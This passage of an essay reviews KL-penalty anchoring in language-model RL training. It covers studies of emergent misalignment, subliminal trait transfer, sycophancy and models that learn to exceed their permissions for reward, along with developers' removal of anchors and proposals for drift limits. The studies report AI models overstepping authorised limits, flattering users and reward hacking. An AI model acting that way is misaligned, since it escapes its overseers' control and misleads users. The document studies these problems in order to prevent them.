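*Safety Instincts* (2025) shows this resistance in a model being trained to refuse harmful requests. With the penalty weight β set to 0.0001, the model withstood 99.7% of attacks, but its scores fell by 5.6 points on a set of reasoning tasks and 3.7 on a coding test. With β = 0.01, it withstood only 93.6%. With an intermediate value of 0.001, it withstood 99.1% and kept its other abilities.

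In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication model, a tight anchor (a penalty with β = 0.3) cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% and also prevented training from suppressing the wrong answers that the checker accepted. The loss of accuracy is roughly what the theory predicts, since at β = 0.3 the best policy can raise a 5% success rate only to about 60%.

### Tests that measure both

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure both an unwanted trait and a useful skill in the same trained models. The ones below cover a single round of training, so they can't show how the trade-off changes as a self-improvement loop continues.

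Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models on solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems generated by a teacher model that was instructed to love a particular animal. The researchers removed every solution that mentioned the animal, but student models can still pick up such a preference from a teacher with the same initial weights. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming that animal as a favourite by 3.3 percentage points and mathematics accuracy by 23.0 points.

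They then added a KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and faded it to zero over the other two. The preference rose by only 0.85 points, while accuracy rose by 22.2. The penalty prevented about three quarters of the drift and gave up 3% of the skill. These figures are averages, and the models differed considerably. One Gemma model accounted for most of the drift, and the penalty reduced the Llama model's accuracy by 7.3 points.

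A second experiment compared different timings. This time the teacher solved the problems in French, and the researchers checked whether a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student would answer English questions in French. The table gives the share of French answers, averaged over training, and the student's mathematics accuracy.

| Penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
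| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The constant penalty prevented the drift but gave up 70% of the gain in mathematics. Applying it only during the first pass prevented nearly as much and gave up 9%. A comparison of constant penalties alone would have made the trade-off look much worse than it needed to be. (The 39.1% for the late penalty is partly an artefact, since the average includes two passes without any penalty.)

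Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why early anchoring works, and a preference for dragons or French is very different from deception. They tried to transmit misalignment the same way but couldn't do it reliably.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied a more serious kind of drift called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four such datasets and tested several defences, including a KL penalty toward the original model. To see whether the defences blocked useful learning, they also trained models on harmless tasks, including algebra with redefined symbols (a plus sign might mean multiplication) and answering questions in Faroese.

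Their best defence mixed in 5% of extra, harmless conversations. They chose conversations to which the original model assigned a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. The first two rows below are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the algebra row is an average over the three levels with redefined symbols.

| Test | No defence | KL penalty | Selected data |
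|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to general questions | 18.8% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Incoherent answers to general questions | 18.1% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Algebra with redefined symbols | 34.0% | 0.3% | 35.7% |
| Questions in Faroese | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.3% |

The penalty prevented more than 90% of the misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the redefined algebra, where its score never rose above the untrained model's. The algebra requires confident answers to which the original model assigns almost no probability, and a KL penalty restricts learning most in such cases. The penalty did no harm in Faroese, although the original model had scored zero there too, so a low initial score is not enough to predict a large loss of capability.

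In a separate test with GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one, a loss of about an eighth of the gain. Most of the results in the table come from single runs, and Kaczér and colleagues measured misalignment and useful learning in different models. The study shows what each defence can do in each setting, but not how much skill and drift the same training run would produce.

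The protection from an early penalty may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. That result conflicts with the success of early anchoring in the French experiment, and it matters for a self-improvement loop because training continues for many rounds.

Adjusting the learning rate doesn't seem to substitute for an anchor. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset, and none gave better general behaviour while fitting the training data equally well.

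### Anchoring only chosen prompts or behaviours

If an ordinary penalty is 3.8 nats for a skill and 0.014 nats for a bad habit, a developer could apply it only on prompts that reveal the habit and leave mathematics prompts unpenalised. The penalty could then be much stronger without directly opposing new mathematical solutions.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this approach against six others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, aiming to confine the bad behaviour to medicine. Their anchor used about 300 examples of good behaviour. Adding these to the training data improved general behaviour only when the examples got extra weight, which made the model learn the task less well. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off, as did DPO. Every method still involved some trade-off between learning the task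 and preserving good behaviour elsewhere.

Their second experiment is closer to ordinary capability training. They taught a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which users sometimes proposed an answer, which was always correct. The model got better at mathematics, including a related operation absent from the examples. It also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. The researchers used corrections of false claims about capital cities as the anchor. The KL penalty again looked promising, but the best balance came from removing the part of each update that would have affected performance on those corrections. Results varied widely across six runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

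The protection also faded with distance from the anchored prompts. Only anchoring on corrections of wrong divisors kept the model from agreeing with wrong divisors. With a selective anchor, the developer therefore has to guess where a disposition will appear, whereas an ordinary penalty at least covers every training prompt. Broader anchoring data may reduce this problem, since the conversations Kaczér and colleagues selected did protect against harmful behaviour learned from a dataset not used in the selection.

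Another option is to anchor only the correct responses. The method in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* keeps the relative frequencies of correct responses close to the reference model's but lets their total probability rise freely. In theory, the model can reach 100% accuracy without any penalty. The method should also preserve the proportion of correct answers that flatter the user, although the paper tests whether models keep old skills, not dispositions.

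A developer can also leave the anchor unchanged and remove the reward's incentive to drift. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents sycophancy from increasing. The change is a penalty on replies that agree with a user's false belief. Among all policies that don't increase sycophancy, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that uncorrected training would produce.

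*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested a direct penalty of this kind on tasks where a model could gain by exceeding its permissions. Before training, the model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Rewarding only task success reduced this to 25.0%, while subtracting reward for violations raised it to 91.7%. The model also did more authorised work than before training, so in this case its behaviour improved without a loss of useful performance. The method depends on an automatic check for each violation, so it doesn't protect against a disposition that nobody has thought to check for.

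## Whether developers loosen anchors, and what that means for safety

An anchor can restrain dispositions that nobody has thought to check for, which a penalty on listed violations can't do. But it works only while developers keep it tight, and doing so can reduce the model's capability. Since early 2025, many developers of open reasoning models have removed the penalty for moving away from the initial model, weakened it, or let the reference model change. They mostly cite speed, performance and stability.

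### The argument from incentives

The argument that developers will loosen anchors starts from the claim that anchoring reduces capability. Developers see that loss at once in their test scores, but they may notice drift late or never. A developer that loosens its anchor gains on rivals that don't, and nothing obliges any of them to keep theirs. So the argument concludes that as self-improvement loops become more valuable, developers will loosen their anchors and the protection will weaken.

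The CARE-RFT experiments illustrate the second step. Dropping the penalty raised mathematics scores but lowered factual accuracy, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the drop in accuracy.

A small example shows how competition could lead developers generally to loosen their anchors. Suppose two developers serve the same customers. If only one loosens its anchor, it wins business worth 10 units from the other. A developer that loosens its anchor is also exposed to drift, and loses an average of 4 units through failures and lost trust. The table gives one developer's result.

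| | Rival keeps its anchor | Rival loosens its anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its anchor | 0 | −10 |
| Developer loosens its anchor | 6 | −4 |

Loosening gives the better result in both columns, so both developers loosen and end up at −4, although both would have had 0 if they had kept their anchors. This can happen even if neither is reckless. Harm to the public makes the outcome worse, but it doesn't affect a developer's choice unless the developer has to pay for it.

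The example also shows where the argument could fail. If an anchor improves the product, loosening it wins no business. If the developer loses more than 10 units from drift, keeping the anchor is better whatever the rival does. An enforceable rule could also change the result directly.

Ackermann and colleagues describe part of this process. They write that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance, and that this has led developers to drop it when training with rule-based rewards. They warn that dropping it when training with a reward model or a model as judge risks reward hacking. Their warning concerns the accuracy of the reward and doesn't rest on rivalry between developers.

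### What the published recipes show

DeepSeek loosened its anchor in January 2025 by periodically updating the reference to balance exploration against stability. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps of training on long reasoning.

Two months later, ByteDance and its academic partners removed the penalty altogether in *DAPO* (2025). They argued that a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from the initial model anyway, so "this restriction is not necessary". This inference is odd from a safety point of view, because someone relying on the anchor to prevent drift would take the same divergence as a reason to keep it.

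DAPO's developers seem to have removed the penalty on principle, without measuring its effect on performance. They report the model's AIME 2024 score rising from 30 to 50 as they added each technique to GRPO, but removing the penalty isn't one of the listed steps. They did measure the effect of loosening a different restraint, clipping. Standard clipping gives no credit for raising a token's probability by more than 20% relative to the policy that sampled it, so there is little incentive to raise a 1% token beyond 1.2%. DAPO raises the limit to 28% to help rare tokens, which increased the score from 36 to 38.

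Other developers soon dropped the penalty too. Ackermann and colleagues name two families of open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, that did so in 2025. In *GRPO++*, an overview of improvements to GRPO, Wolfe notes that developers often omit the penalty for reasoning models, and that it is absent from all the work the overview covers.

The 2026 recipes give more direct reasons. *GLM-5* (2026) removed the KL penalty from an existing method "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert, who helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The developers chose the higher reward and set β to zero in the final recipe.

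*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is the main exception among the large models. DeepSeek kept the penalty in a training stage that combined reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences. But it found that the best strength for the penalty depends on the kind of task, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

| Date | Recipe | Penalty toward a reference model | Stated reason |
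|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* | Yes, with the reference replaced every 400 steps | Balance exploration and stability |
| March 2025 | *DAPO* | None | The model diverges far from its start anyway |
| 2025 | Skywork-OR1 | None in the released models | Scores stopped improving with the penalty |
| July 2025 | NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* | β = 0.0001, with repeated resets | The penalty adds stability and variety, and resets stop it dominating |
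| December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Yes, but weak or absent for some domains, such as mathematics | Better performance |
| February 2026 | *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | None | Faster improvement |
| June 2026 | TMax, as reported by Lambert | None | A small penalty lowered the reward |
| 2026 | *Ring-Zero*, trillion-parameter model | β = 0.0001, with the reference replaced every 400 steps, then none in the last stage | The penalty prevented a crash in a smaller version |

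Smaller projects vary more. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, sets β to zero. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) trains two agents in a self-improvement loop with no penalty toward a reference model. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still uses a fixed anchor, with a penalty toward the frozen initial model.

The record fits the argument's conclusion better than its account of how anchors loosen. Several developers dropped the penalty within a year of adopting checkable rewards, before self-improvement loops were worth much, though DeepSeek still had one at the end of 2025. If rising commercial value were steadily loosening anchors, we would expect β to shrink from one model generation to the next.

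Moonshot AI's Kimi models come closer to the predicted trend. In Jiaqi's (2025) notes on the mathematics of Kimi K1.5, titled *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*, the reference model in the objective has an iteration number, which fits the moving anchor that Huang and colleagues describe. Lambert reports that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. K2's loss still kept each new policy near the latest one, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

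These recipes come from developers who publish them. Closed laboratories disclose much less, and even open models come with gaps. DAPO's developers complain that OpenAI's post about its o1 model and DeepSeek's report on R1 both conceal key details. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, add that DeepSeek withheld R1's training data and configurations. A closed laboratory might keep a tighter anchor because it has more of a reputation to lose, or a looser one because nobody outside can check, and the open recipes don't show which.

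### Training with tools brings back a different anchor

Lambert observes that regularisation has returned as developers train models to use tools. But it now limits how far the policy can move from the version that sampled the responses, and that version is updated throughout training.

The reason is that small numerical differences compound over long tasks. An agent may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and developers often generate its responses with one program and train it with another. The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same token. If they differed by 0.1% in the same direction on each of 10,000 tokens, the probability of the whole response would differ by a factor of about 22,000. The weights may also have changed by the time the agent finishes. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

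To fix this, GLM-5 compares the two programs' probabilities for every token and ignores the token if one is more than twice the other. (Its developers write this limit as β = 2, but β isn't a penalty coefficient here.) DeepSeek-V3.2 ignores whole responses if they scored below average and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them.

Restraints of this kind can help. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch using GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) toward the policy that had just written the responses. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward was a rare one at the end of the task, and errors increased during training. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) tested a KL-based method on responses from out-of-date policies. It had higher average accuracy than GRPO in every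 matched comparison, at both learning rates tested. Doubling the width of GRPO's clipping range made training less stable.

But an anchor to the latest policy limits only how fast the model changes, not how far it can end up from its starting point. Suppose a token's probability rises by 28% in each round of sampling and updating, the most that DAPO's clipping rewards. After twenty rounds it is about 140 times as high, so a token that began at 0.1% is at about 14%, even though no single round would have looked unusual.

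KL divergence has also found a use in preserving skills. GLM-5's developers found that training for one goal after another gradually damaged earlier abilities. As a final stage, they trained the model on prompts from its earlier stages, with the final checkpoint of each stage as a teacher. The model writes a response, and each token gets credit equal to

log(teacher's probability) − log(model's probability).

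Averaged over the model's own responses, this is the negative of the model's KL divergence from the teacher, so training pulls the model toward the teacher. The stage therefore anchors the model to its best version of each skill instead of to the initial model.

DeepSeek describes a related design for its V4 models. It trains separate experts for different domains with GRPO, then trains one model to imitate them all. *DeepSeek V4* reports using more than ten of these experts as teachers and comparing the probabilities of every possible next token to reduce noise. If an expert has picked up an unwanted disposition along with its skill, this kind of anchor can pass on both.

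### Objections to the argument

Developers keep anchors that help them, even when no rule requires it. NVIDIA and the Ring-Zero team both kept a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.0001 to support long training runs. But a penalty this small may do very little to limit changes in a model's dispositions. Under the best anchored policy, a disposition that earns an extra 0.01 of reward would have its odds multiplied by e^100. To hold the increase in its odds to 10%, β would have to be about 0.1, a thousand times larger. Real training rarely gets near the best policy, so the actual drift could be far smaller, but the limit would then come from the length of training rather than the penalty.

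It also seems unfair to call the change since 2025 an escape from a safety measure. Developers had used the penalty largely to stop policies from exploiting reward models, and many then switched to rewards that are harder to exploit. DAPO's developers chose rule-based rewards for this reason. Lambert, too, attributes the penalty's smaller role to checkable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation.

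This reply defends developers against a charge of bad faith that the argument doesn't need to make. Even if developers adopted an anchor for performance, it can also have restrained the model's dispositions, and removing it removes that restraint. The reply is also weaker for training that goes beyond checkable answers. GLM-5's general training includes factual accuracy, empathy and writing quality. It combines rules with two kinds of learned reward, one of which its developers acknowledge is more open to exploitation. If a developer applies a penalty-free recipe from mathematics to tasks like these, the original justification no longer applies.

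Some restraint remains even when developers remove the penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions to a new task that stay closest to the original model, because it learns from the model's own responses. In their experiments, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot. Another study Lambert describes changed the rules of a navigation task after training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

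This natural restraint makes an unpenalised loop safer than it might seem, especially on tasks the model can nearly do already, but it doesn't limit how far the model can move. If the starting model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the closest policy that always solves it is still 13.8 nats away, and a loop that keeps moving to harder problems has to keep moving further from its starting point. A bias in the reward also changes which solutions count as good, so the nearest high-reward policy may have a bad habit.

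Developers do sometimes notice drift. GLM-5's developers noticed that training on a model's own outputs makes its writing more verbose and formulaic, so they brought in responses by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". They also noticed the loss of earlier skills. Both problems make a product visibly worse, so developers have good reason to look for them and fix them. They may have less reason to fix flattery, which may make a product more popular, at least for a while. The second step of the argument is therefore most plausible for dispositions that users like or that rarely show.

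#### Cheaper anchors

Better anchoring methods could shrink the gain from loosening. Some of the harm that developers attributed to anchoring may have come from the usual estimate of the divergence, which can give a few tokens very large weight. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers found that the resulting noisy updates accumulate and make training unstable. They corrected the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. Even then, they found that the model could do better at mathematics with little or no penalty for diverging.

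Part of the cost doesn't come from bad estimates, however. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that a KL penalty on the whole policy always leaves the success rate short of 100%, whichever direction of KL it uses. If q is the success rate before training and z the rate afterwards, the best policy under forward KL maximises

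z − β · [q · log(q/z) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − z))].

As z approaches 1, the last term grows without limit, so the best z is below 1 for every positive β. For a problem with a 1% starting success rate, forward KL with β = 0.1 raises the rate to about 90%, compared with 99.6% for the usual reverse KL. At β = 0.001, forward KL reaches 99.9%. A developer can make the shortfall negligible by loosening the penalty, but can't remove it without changing what the penalty covers.

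Anchors limited to correct responses or to chosen prompts could restrain a model's dispositions while leaving its skills almost free to improve. Developers would then have little commercial incentive to loosen them. Gradient regularisation helps less here, because it protects against a faulty reward but doesn't hold dispositions in place.

#### Loosening can sometimes improve safety

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers trained models to stay safe after later fine-tuning. Among KL budgets small enough to preserve helpfulness and variety, larger ones produced models that were safer after that fine-tuning. A tight budget left training too little room to find a policy whose good behaviour would survive changes to the weights.

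So a developer that loosens its anchor during safety training may be doing the right thing. The best time to freeze the reference is after that training, when the model has the dispositions the developer wants to keep. The incentive argument applies most directly to the capability training that follows.

#### Accepting the cost

A developer could also keep an anchor that limits its model's gains simply because it cares about safety. But the anchor would reduce gains in every training run, and the developer would get little public credit for keeping it because outsiders can't see whether it is still there. In the example above, a developer that keeps its anchor while its rival loosens still loses 10 units, whatever its reason for keeping it.

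### What would make an anchor hold

A workable rule would be based on how far the model has moved from a vetted checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that has passed a safety evaluation. Requiring a particular β wouldn't work, because the same β can have very different effects depending on how the code normalises rewards and estimates the divergence, and a developer can reset the reference without changing β.

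#### Disclosing drift

Measuring drift doesn't require a penalty. Lambert shows an open training run with β = 0 that still recorded the KL divergence from the initial model. A developer that doesn't want to anchor could therefore still report how far each new model has moved, though it would have to run the vetted checkpoint on a sample of responses.

The report should include both directions of KL. Suppose the vetted model warns users about a dangerous request 20% of the time, and the new model does so 0.01% of the time. Reverse KL, the usual measure, rises by only about 0.22 nats, while forward KL rises by about 1.34.

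A rare behaviour can go unnoticed even when both numbers are reported, so a useful report would also count specific behaviours. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations instead of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 conversations should find about ten cases instead of one. That difference is much easier to notice than the 0.014 nats the same change adds to the total divergence.

Large changes in a model can fail to show up in summary figures such as training loss. During one stage of training for the 3.7-billion-parameter model in the open *K2-Horizon* family (2026), the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no corresponding spike in the training loss. This happened before reinforcement learning and concerned knowledge rather than dispositions, but a change in behaviour could go unnoticed in the same way.

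K2-Horizon's developers published their training logs for all stages and model sizes, including regular test results, so detailed disclosure is practical for an open developer. A closed lab would probably need to give an outside evaluator access to the vetted checkpoint and the new model. The evaluator should keep some of the test prompts secret, because the developer could otherwise keep the model close to the checkpoint on the prompts it knew and let it drift on others.

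#### Limiting total drift across resets

A limit on total drift would let developers use any training method they liked, with any reference and any number of resets. They would compare each checkpoint with the vetted one before using it to start another round. They couldn't rely on the sum of the divergences from each round, because it can badly understate the total drift.

A single limit on all prompts would have the same flaw as an ordinary KL penalty, because a limit loose enough to allow a rare mathematical skill would also allow a large increase in bad behaviour. Separate limits would make more sense, with a tight one on prompts that reveal dispositions and a loose one, or none, on mathematics and code. But somebody would have to choose the right prompts, as with selective anchors.

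When a model reaches its limit, the developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint and train differently. Developers already return to earlier checkpoints routinely. K2-Horizon's developers did so 40 times while pretraining their largest model, mostly after sudden jumps in the loss, and once discarded 4,217 training steps.

Alternatively, the developer could repeat the full safety evaluation and, if the model passes, make it the new anchor. The limit would then require repeated evaluations instead of permanently capping capability.

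A bad behaviour could still become more common over repeated approvals. Suppose an evaluation detects the behaviour only if its rate has at least doubled since the last approved model. If the rate grows by half with each model, ten models in a row can pass while it rises from 0.1% to nearly 6%. Evaluators would therefore need to compare each model with the first vetted checkpoint as well as the last approved one.

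#### Changing the incentives

Disclosure changes developers' behaviour only if someone acts on it. Customers might avoid a model that has drifted far without a new evaluation, or an insurer might charge more to cover it. In the example with two developers, loosening the anchor is worth 6 units more than keeping it, whatever the rival does. A penalty above 6 units would reverse that choice if detection were certain, but the penalty would have to exceed 12 if inspectors caught only half of violations.

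A legal limit on loosening anchors would remove the disadvantage of being the only developer to comply, provided it covered all serious competitors. A limit in one country could move business to developers elsewhere. A voluntary commitment could also work if breaking it had serious enough consequences, but each developer would need to believe that its rivals were keeping theirs. Public measurements from a shared test would help.

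Such a rule would also have to say which models it covers. A developer could keep its released models within the limit while an internal model drifted much further. In a self-improvement loop, the internal model matters at least as much as the released ones, because its outputs become the next model's training data. The rule would therefore have to require measurement from the point when a developer uses a model to train its successor, even if it never releases that model.
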